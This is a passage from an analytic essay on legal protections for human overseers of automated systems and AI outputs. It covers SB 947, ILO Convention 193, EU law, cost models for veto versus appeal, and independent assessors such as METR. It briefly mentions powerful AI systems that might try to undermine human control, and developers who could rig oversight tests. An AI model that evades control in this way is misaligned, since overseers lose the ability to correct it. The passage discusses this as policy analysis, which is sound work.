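The number of raters the law leaves out depends on who counts as an employee. The law defines employing someone as engaging them or "suffering or permitting" them to work, which is broad language from California's wage rules. Under the state's usual test, a company that calls a worker a contractor must show that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. A platform that sells ratings would struggle to show that rating is outside its usual business. But a rater would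 first have to contest her status, which could take far longer than finding other work. Raters on a vendor's payroll are in a stronger position, because the law covers labour contractors and companies that employ people indirectly.

Under SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to dismiss an employee must tell her so in a notice and confirm that a person corroborated the result. She can ask for a description of her data, but earlier versions of the bill would have given her a copy of the data from the previous 12 months. The corroboration requirement provides only a weak veto over the dismissal, and the employee has no right to a review afterward.

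Lawmakers also removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. California's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that wrongly dismissed 300 people by score would owe $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Courts could increase that total by adding other remedies, including punitive damages. Even so, a large company might find the penalty cheaper than paying people to review each case.

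### The ILO's convention

The ILO's conference adopted Convention 193 in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It applies to online work as well as driving and delivery, regardless of a worker's employment status. It can therefore cover people who label data or moderate content through a platform, including the contract raters whom SB 947 may not cover.

If software suspends, deactivates or terminates a platform worker, Article 15 of ILO Convention No. 193 lets her request a review "as appropriate", and platforms must have "appropriate human involvement". The convention therefore provides for an appeal but doesn't require a person to decide on the removal beforehand. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the reviewer must be able to examine the facts, consider the worker's explanation and reverse the decision.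 He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers may prefer a weaker reading. The two sides agreed on the article in closed-door talks, so there is little record to settle what "appropriate" means.

De Stefano also reads the convention's ban on removals for unlawful reasons as covering arbitrary or groundless removals, because these can breach the legal principle of good faith. On that reading, a rater removed for being right might be able to challenge the removal, even if a person had approved it.

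The convention binds only countries that ratify it. In December 2026, Simet and Bacciarelli were still calling on governments to ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one would take effect in June 2027 at the earliest.

None of this helps an overseer in an ordinary workplace, where algorithmic management is also common. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 90 percent of American managers and 79 percent of European ones worked at firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool. The article suggests using the convention's rules on explanation and review as a benchmark outside platforms too.

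### Overseers with protection of their own

A right to human review protects anyone scored by an automated system, but it gives an overseer no special protection for disagreeing with a machine, even though her job often requires it.

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to protecting overseers from removal. Under Article 10(2), platforms must employ enough people to oversee the effects of their automated decisions and give those people authority to override the decisions. Overseers also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

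But these people check the software that manages workers. The supervisor who reads the hypothetical reviewer's ten answers and reinstates her is probably one of them, but the reviewer isn't, because she checks an AI's answers.

Even the supervisor's protection is uncertain. Suppose she overrides the software in 30 percent of cases while her colleagues override it in 5 percent, and the platform dismisses her. She will say that overriding is her job, and the platform will say that she does it badly. The directive provides no test for deciding who is right. It sometimes requires a platform to prove why it dismissed someone, but only for platform workers who have exercised their own rights under the directive. An ordinary employee on a review team would have to rely on national law.

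The GDPR, which has dealt with a similar problem for longer, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks whether they handle personal data lawfully. Under Article 38(3), they may not tell her how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it, and she reports to the highest level of management. In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice allowed Germany to go further and permit dismissal only for serious cause. It added that national law must not prevent the dismissal of an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or doesn't carry out her tasks properly. A company could therefore remove an incompetent officer, but removing one because she had objected to more projects than average would be risky.

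The AI Act covers many more overseers but protects them less. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, so a caseworker who checks a benefits algorithm should have authority to overrule it. Yet neither article prohibits her employer from dismissing her for overruling it too often. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but flagging a wrong output isn't usually reporting a breach.

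Software that evaluates workers or helps decide whether to dismiss them is also high-risk if it counts as AI. Software that only compares an agreement percentage with a fixed threshold may not count, since European Commission guidelines exclude basic data processing. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the duties for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

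### A lawful removal of the wrong person

Suppose the invented reviewer works in Estonia for a platform that follows the directive's wording carefully. On her first day, the platform tells her that it tracks how often reviewers agree with the majority and closes accounts that score below 96 percent. When she scores 95, a manager looks at the number, decides to remove her and sends her the reasons the same day. She asks for a review, and a week later she receives a detailed letter explaining that the software counted her ten disagreements correctly.

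The platform may have complied with Articles 9, 10 and 11 even though nobody has read the ten answers. A court could find the manager's decision or the reply inadequate, but no provision explicitly requires anyone to check whether an overseer's objections were right. None of these laws forbids an employer to score overseers on agreement or sets a minimum reliability for a score that can end someone's role.

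A platform might also keep a rater's account open but stop sending her tasks. Article 10(5) covers decisions "of equivalent detriment", and De Stefano thinks the ILO's convention can cover blocked access to tasks. SB 947 applies only to discipline and termination. Courts have yet to decide how much work a rater must lose before she has effectively lost her role.

Outside assessors have even less legal protection, because these laws protect individuals. If OpenAI ended Transluce's pilot early, it would be ending an agreement with an organisation, and Transluce's staff might keep their jobs but lose access to the models they were checking. Any right to human review beforehand would have to come from the agreement.

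## When a veto or an appeal is needed

If the law lets an organisation choose between automatic removal, an appeal and a veto, the choice depends largely on how much harm the organisation's mistakes would do. Suppose a company has 1,000 overseers, and 50 of them are unfit for the job. Its score flags 90 percent of the unfit overseers and 5 percent of the fit ones, an average of 45 unfit people and 47.5 fit ones. More than half of the people it flags are fit, because fit overseers outnumber unfit ones 19 to 1.

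Under automatic removal, all of them go. Now suppose a reviewer with a veto looks at each case first. She clears 70 percent of the fit overseers and wrongly clears 20 percent of the unfit ones, so she prevents about 33 wrongful removals and keeps 9 more unfit overseers. If L is the cost of wrongly removing a fit overseer and K is the cost of keeping an unfit one, she does more good than harm when

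33.25·L > 9·K, which means K < 3.7·L.

Leaving aside the resources it takes, the review is worthwhile unless keeping one unfit overseer does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as wrongly removing a fit one.

That figure would fall to about 1.5 with a weaker reviewer who cleared 43 percent of the fit overseers and 31 percent of the unfit ones, roughly the rates in the earlier illustration based on Allegheny's call screeners. It would also fall if more of the overseers were unfit. With 200 unfit overseers in the 1,000, the original reviewer would save 28 fit overseers and keep 36 unfit ones, so review would be worthwhile only if losing a fit overseer was clearly worse than keeping an unfit one.

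Reviewers also have to be paid. If the two mistakes cost the same, 92.5 reviews produce a gain of 24.25·L, so each review is worth about a quarter of the cost of a wrongful removal. A company that loses $4,000 whenever it wrongly removes a trained overseer could spend about $1,000 on each review.

### How little an appeal changes

Suppose the company instead removes everyone the score flags and lets them appeal to the same reviewer. If only a tenth appeal, she reinstates about 3 of the 47.5 fit overseers.

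| | Automatic removal | Appeal, used by a tenth | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit overseers removed | 47.5 | 44.2 | 14.3 |
| Unfit overseers still in place | 5 | 5.9 | 14 |
| Cases reviewed | 0 | 9.3 | 92.5 |

A tenth is a realistic appeal rate. In Medicare Advantage, the rate was 11.5 percent in 2024, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Most of those appeals again succeeded at least in part, so a good chance of winning doesn't seem to be enough to make most people appeal. Success rates also vary by type of insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives newer reversal rates of 67 percent in Medicare Advantage and 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes. An overseer who has lost her income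 has a strong reason to appeal, but a contractor who can work on several platforms has less reason to.

The people who appeal may not be those with the most to complain about. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined appeals against property tax assessments from 2021 to 2024. Homeowners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to appeal and less likely to hire professional help, although those who did appeal won somewhat larger reductions. Raters who write fluent English or know a manager may similarly be more likely to challenge a removal.

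A company that relies on appeals also learns little about how accurate its score is. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) describes a similar problem in professional baseball, where the umpire makes the initial call and players can request an automated review. Because players challenge only some calls, everyone sees only some of the disagreements between the umpire and the machine. The company in the example would discover only 3 wrongful removals and could easily conclude that its score worked very well.

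Each appeal here saves as many fit overseers as each review under a veto, but there are too few appeals. A company short of reviewers could choose the cases itself. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks hiring decisions by how strongly its method indicates bias. Reviewing the top 5 percent found 55 percent of the applicants whom the decisions had harmed, while reviewing 5 percent at random found 6 percent. A company could likewise start with the overseers whose objections a second check most often supports. It would still need to review some random cases, because a ranking finds only the kind of mistake it is designed to detect.

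### Whether the company can undo a removal

L is small when the company can quickly undo the harm. A rater whose account closes on Monday and reopens on Wednesday, with pay for the lost days, has suffered little. The Outlier worker also got an account back, but after three months without pay. A dismissed caseworker may have taken another job by the time she wins her appeal, and reinstating her doesn't help the claimants whose cases went wrong while she was away.

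Canada already links human involvement to considerations like these. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) explains that Canadian federal institutions must sort automated decision systems into four levels. The level depends on whether people can reverse the effects, how long the effects last, how vulnerable the affected people are and what recourse they have. At the highest level, the institution must keep a human in the loop.

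### What the AI's errors cost

Suppose each overseer sees 100 of the AI's errors a year. A fit overseer catches 80 of them and an unfit one catches 30. If the reviewer wrongly clears an unfit overseer, that overseer stays until the next quarterly test and misses about 12.5 more errors than a fit one would. If each missed error costs $100, the cost of that mistake, K, is $1,250. If replacing a fit overseer costs $3,000, which is L, then K is less than half of L and the veto is clearly worthwhile. But if each missed error costs $2,000, K is $25,000, more than eight times L, and the veto does more harm than good.

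Costly errors therefore favour automatic removal if the replacement is as good as the person removed. But the reviewer who lost her login caught 80 percent of errors, while most of her colleagues caught 40 percent. Replacing her with one of them would let through 40 more errors a year, which at $2,000 each adds $80,000 to L. K is now less than a third of L, so the veto is again worth its cost.

A score that penalises disagreement is especially likely to remove people like her. Rare errors make this worse, because she gets few chances to catch one while every false alarm still counts against her. If the AI's errors are rare but serious, the company needs a reviewer who can veto removals, and a way to limit the damage an unfit overseer can do before the reviewer decides.

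### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A veto matters less when the score compares the overseer's decisions with independently established answers. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses tests of this kind, in which overseers would monitor a system for a set time while testers recorded whether the overseers spotted bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and correctly overrode the system. A low score on such a test is evidence against the overseer, whereas a low score for agreement with the AI may instead reflect the AI's errors.

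Even a test with known answers is unsafe if the AI's developer controls it. A developer that wanted fewer objections could mark its model's doubtful answers as correct. Using the AI to grade the overseers causes a similar problem unintentionally, because a model that consistently gets one kind of question wrong will mark down every overseer who gets those questions right.

Letting software remove overseers, with a prompt appeal, is therefore reasonable when the company can quickly reinstate them, the AI's errors do little harm, the answers are well established and someone independent controls the test. If any of these conditions fails badly, the case for a veto is strong. Having no appeal at all is hard to justify, since appeals in the example require only nine reviews for 1,000 overseers.

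### A rater who fails clear test questions

Suppose a platform gives each rater 40 test questions with clear answers and suspends anyone who gets fewer than 32 right. A rater who answers 95 percent of questions correctly has about a 1 in 7,700 chance of failing, so the platform has little reason to have a person check every failure for bad luck.

Errors in the answer key are a bigger worry. If 3 of the 40 answers in the key are wrong, the same rater loses those 3 marks every time and fails if she makes 6 or more mistakes on the other 37. Her chance of failing rises to about 1 in 105, so the platform would suspend about 95 of every 10,000 equally careful raters instead of about 1.

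The platform could catch most of this without a veto. Its software could flag any test question that many otherwise accurate raters get wrong, and an expert could check the answer. A suspended rater should see the questions she failed so she can challenge the answer key. If she is right, the platform should rescore everyone who took the test, including those who never appealed. Where European law requires a person to decide whether to close an account, the platform would still need that decision.

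### A caseworker who often overrides

Suppose two caseworkers each handle 1,000 benefits cases, and the algorithm's recommendation is wrong in 100 of them. The first caseworker overrides it far more often than the second.

| | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 150 | 40 |
| Overrides that are right | 90 | 36 |
| Overrides that are wrong | 60 | 4 |
| Algorithm's errors missed | 10 | 64 |
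| Wrong decisions in total | 70 | 68 |

A score based on overrides would remove the first caseworker. A supervisor who read only the overrides might agree, since the first caseworker is right in 60 percent of hers and the second in 90 percent. But the two make almost the same number of wrong decisions, and more of the second caseworker's are failures to correct the algorithm. If such a failure does three times as much harm as a mistaken override, the first caseworker does 90 points of harm and the second does 196.

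A supervisor can discover this only by also reading cases where the caseworkers agreed with the algorithm. About 1 percent of the first caseworker's agreements are wrong, compared with almost 7 percent of her colleague's. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend reviewing agreements as well as disagreements, and say that overriding should not hurt anyone's career under a throughput metric.

This caseworker's dismissal should be subject to a human veto. Her score isn't based on independent evidence of whether her overrides were right, a dismissal is hard to undo, and a claimant who wrongly loses benefits may never find out why. But the veto shouldn't make her impossible to dismiss. If 130 of her 150 overrides had been wrong, a supervisor who had read them would have good grounds to retrain or remove her.

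### An outside assessor who disputes a risk report

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up that AI brings to its research at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic therefore privately shared some of the doubts that would lower METR's score on a measure of agreement.

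Nobody could supply a set of correct answers instead. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She also writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

Removing an assessor is also hard to undo. An assessor who loses access in October can't return in December and watch October's training run. The developer has the most to gain from the removal, so a veto held by its own staff would provide little protection. Someone outside the company needs the power to block the removal.

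Current agreements mainly protect what an assessor can publish. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended heavily on that evidence. It can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). These rights let METR explain a disagreement, but they don't protect its access to the company afterwards.

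METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave even less protection. A company could leave without any announcement until it approved the release of its non-public information. Companies could instead agree to announce any early exit, give the assessor written reasons and let an outside panel decide whether the assessment should continue. If the assessor had leaked trade secrets, the panel could let the company end the assessment.

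### Fear of the score

Overseers can start protecting their scores long before anyone loses a job, as naviHealth's case managers seem to have done. A veto might come too late to prevent this. In the company with 1,000 overseers, the veto keeps about 33 fit people from being removed, each of whom catches 80 errors a year. If their posts would otherwise have stayed empty all year, the veto prevents about 2,660 missed errors, and fewer if the posts would have been filled sooner. The 950 fit overseers would normally catch 76,000 errors a year. If fear of the score makes them let through 4 percent of those, the company misses 3,040 errors, more than the veto prevents.

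*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an overseer needs, drawn from earlier research: the ability to spot an error, the power to stop it, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. A threat of removal can weaken that motivation even in an overseer who keeps her post.

Assessors sometimes hold back even when no metric is used to score them. METR disclosed that its need for good relations with AI companies had affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is partly ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR made these choices even though the companies had no right to approve the final report, so an assessor threatened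 with removal could well hold back more.

Individual review should reduce overseers' fear of removal. In the example, it lowers a fit overseer's risk from 5 percent to 1.5 percent, and overseers who trust the reviewer may flag errors more freely. But having to justify objections may also discourage them, since an overseer who has just spent a week defending ten correct objections may hesitate to raise an eleventh.

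### The power to suspend a metric

If the score itself is faulty, someone must be able to stop its use. A high reversal rate can be a warning sign. The reviewer in the example overturns 42 of 92.5 removals, or 46 percent, which suggests that the company needs a better score as well as a reviewer. The score would have to flag about 1.2 percent of fit overseers, instead of 5 percent, for only one in five flagged overseers to be fit.

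But the reversal rate won't reveal metric capture, because overseers who have learned to game the score don't get flagged. A better warning sign is agreement scores rising while detection rates on seeded test cases fall. A company could also tell a random half of its teams that the score will have no consequences for six months, and plant errors in the work that all the teams review. If the exempt teams catch more errors than the others, the threat of removal was doing harm. If they catch fewer, some pressure was useful, and the company can look for a better way to apply it.

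The person responsible for suspending the metric shouldn't have targets that depend on it, and needs the authority to suspend it. Darapaneni and colleagues cite research by Metcalf and others, which found that ethics teams that can't stop a product are only advisory, and that organisations cut advisory teams first.

Suspending the metric should halt pending removals the same day. The company could keep collecting scores but should not use them against anyone until it fixes the fault. It should also reopen earlier removals that relied on the metric, as Michigan had to do with its fraud findings. Any reviewer who sees the same flaw in several cases should be able to request a suspension, because an individual overseer may not know that others have lost their jobs for the same reason.

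### Leaving a bad overseer in place

A veto takes time, and an unfit overseer can do harm during the review. The company could suspend her at once and review the case promptly. Suppose it suspends her on full pay of $200 a day and somebody else covers her work. An unfit overseer misses 50 more errors a year than a fit one, or about one every five working days. At $2,000 an error, that comes to $400 a day. Since 49 percent of the flagged overseers are unfit, suspending a flagged person saves an average of about $195 a day, slightly less than the $200 it costs.

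If each error costs $100, suspending the overseer would save only about $10 a day. For ordinary negligence, it may be better to let her keep working while a colleague checks a sample of her decisions.

If an overseer who takes bribes does $5,000 of harm a day, suspending a suspect is worthwhile even if the chance of guilt is only a little over 4 percent. A suspect who stays could also destroy evidence. But a low score is a poor way to find corrupt overseers. David Daugherty, the Social Security judge who took payments from a lawyer, decided an exceptionally high number of cases. Evidence of payments, altered records or secret contact with an interested party is a better reason to suspend someone.

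Suspension needs a deadline, because an indefinite suspension is effectively removal. Five working days would often be enough to read a disputed sample. If nobody has decided by then, the overseer should return to work unless the reviewer gives written reasons for needing longer. The company should pay her during the suspension, because otherwise she bears the cost of the delay and the company has less reason to hurry. Where the EU's platform rules apply, a person has to order the suspension itself.

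Even a short suspension can do lasting damage to an outside assessment. If a developer suspends its assessor for the two weeks before a release, the assessor may miss the decision to release. The developer could suspend only the access the assessor is accused of misusing, and postpone the disputed release until the panel has ruled. The expense of postponing would discourage the developer from making weak accusations.

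### Choosing the reviewer

The reviewer should have done the overseer's job or very similar work. She shouldn't be the manager whose product the overseer delayed, the person who designed the score, or anyone whose evaluation depends on agreeing with the score.

Other overseers are an obvious choice to review a removal, because they know the work. In four workshops that Faas and colleagues ran with experts in computer science and psychology, participants who had overseen an AI grading system wanted to be able to exchange views with other overseers. But colleagues can miss the same errors. In the invented company, most of the team missed the eight extra errors that the removed reviewer caught, so a panel of her colleagues that voted from memory would probably confirm her removal. Panel members need the source material behind each answer, and an expert from another team should also take part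 in the decision.

Reviewers also need time. The workshop participants had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. A reviewer who must decide forty removals in a morning is in a similar position. To keep her from simply confirming them, the company can limit how many cases she handles in a day and require a written reason whether she agrees or disagrees with the software. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend requiring written reasons in both cases to guard against automation bias.

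It is hard to find a reviewer for outside assessors whom neither side pays or befriends. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said when announcing this arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

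METR is in a better position financially because it relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them. But Gyges points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. He argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor.

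Some closeness between assessors and developers is hard to avoid in a small field, and an assessor without inside knowledge may miss a lot. The panel that decides whether an assessor stays can be more distant from developers. Several developers could pay into a common fund for the panel, and a body outside the companies could appoint its members for fixed terms. The panel would hear disputes about many assessments, so no single developer could end a member's income by withdrawing.

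### The records a reviewer needs

An overseer's file should contain the disputed outputs, their source material, the reasons she gave at the time, and a random sample of outputs she passed. A file of only her objections can't show what she missed. The reviewer also needs to know which version of the AI produced each output and how the company calculated the score. If the company changed the threshold, the file should record who changed it and why.

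A decision is hard to overturn on the basis of a brief file, though a thorough one takes longer to read. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals at an e-commerce business, 19 of which succeeded. The successful appeals involved an average of 4.89 investigative steps, and the others 2.00. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers may have needed more steps to justify a reversal than a refusal. Still, a company that allows time for only two checks per case should expect few reversals.

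Overseers can make an appeal easier to review by identifying the exact mistake. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that scientists whose code an AI system has reviewed point to the log, file or setting that corrects the system's reading. If the correction was accepted, the system would produce a new report and record the change in a versioned log, while human editors kept the final say. The removed reviewer could similarly cite the passage that proves one of the AI's answers wrong. The company would then correct the scores of everyone who had judged that answer.

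She can do this only if she can still see the answers after her login stops working. So the company should send her the disputed items with the notice of removal, and keep the complete file for at least as long as she can appeal or go to court. Without those records, she would be in the same position as the Robodebt recipients who no longer had their old payslips.
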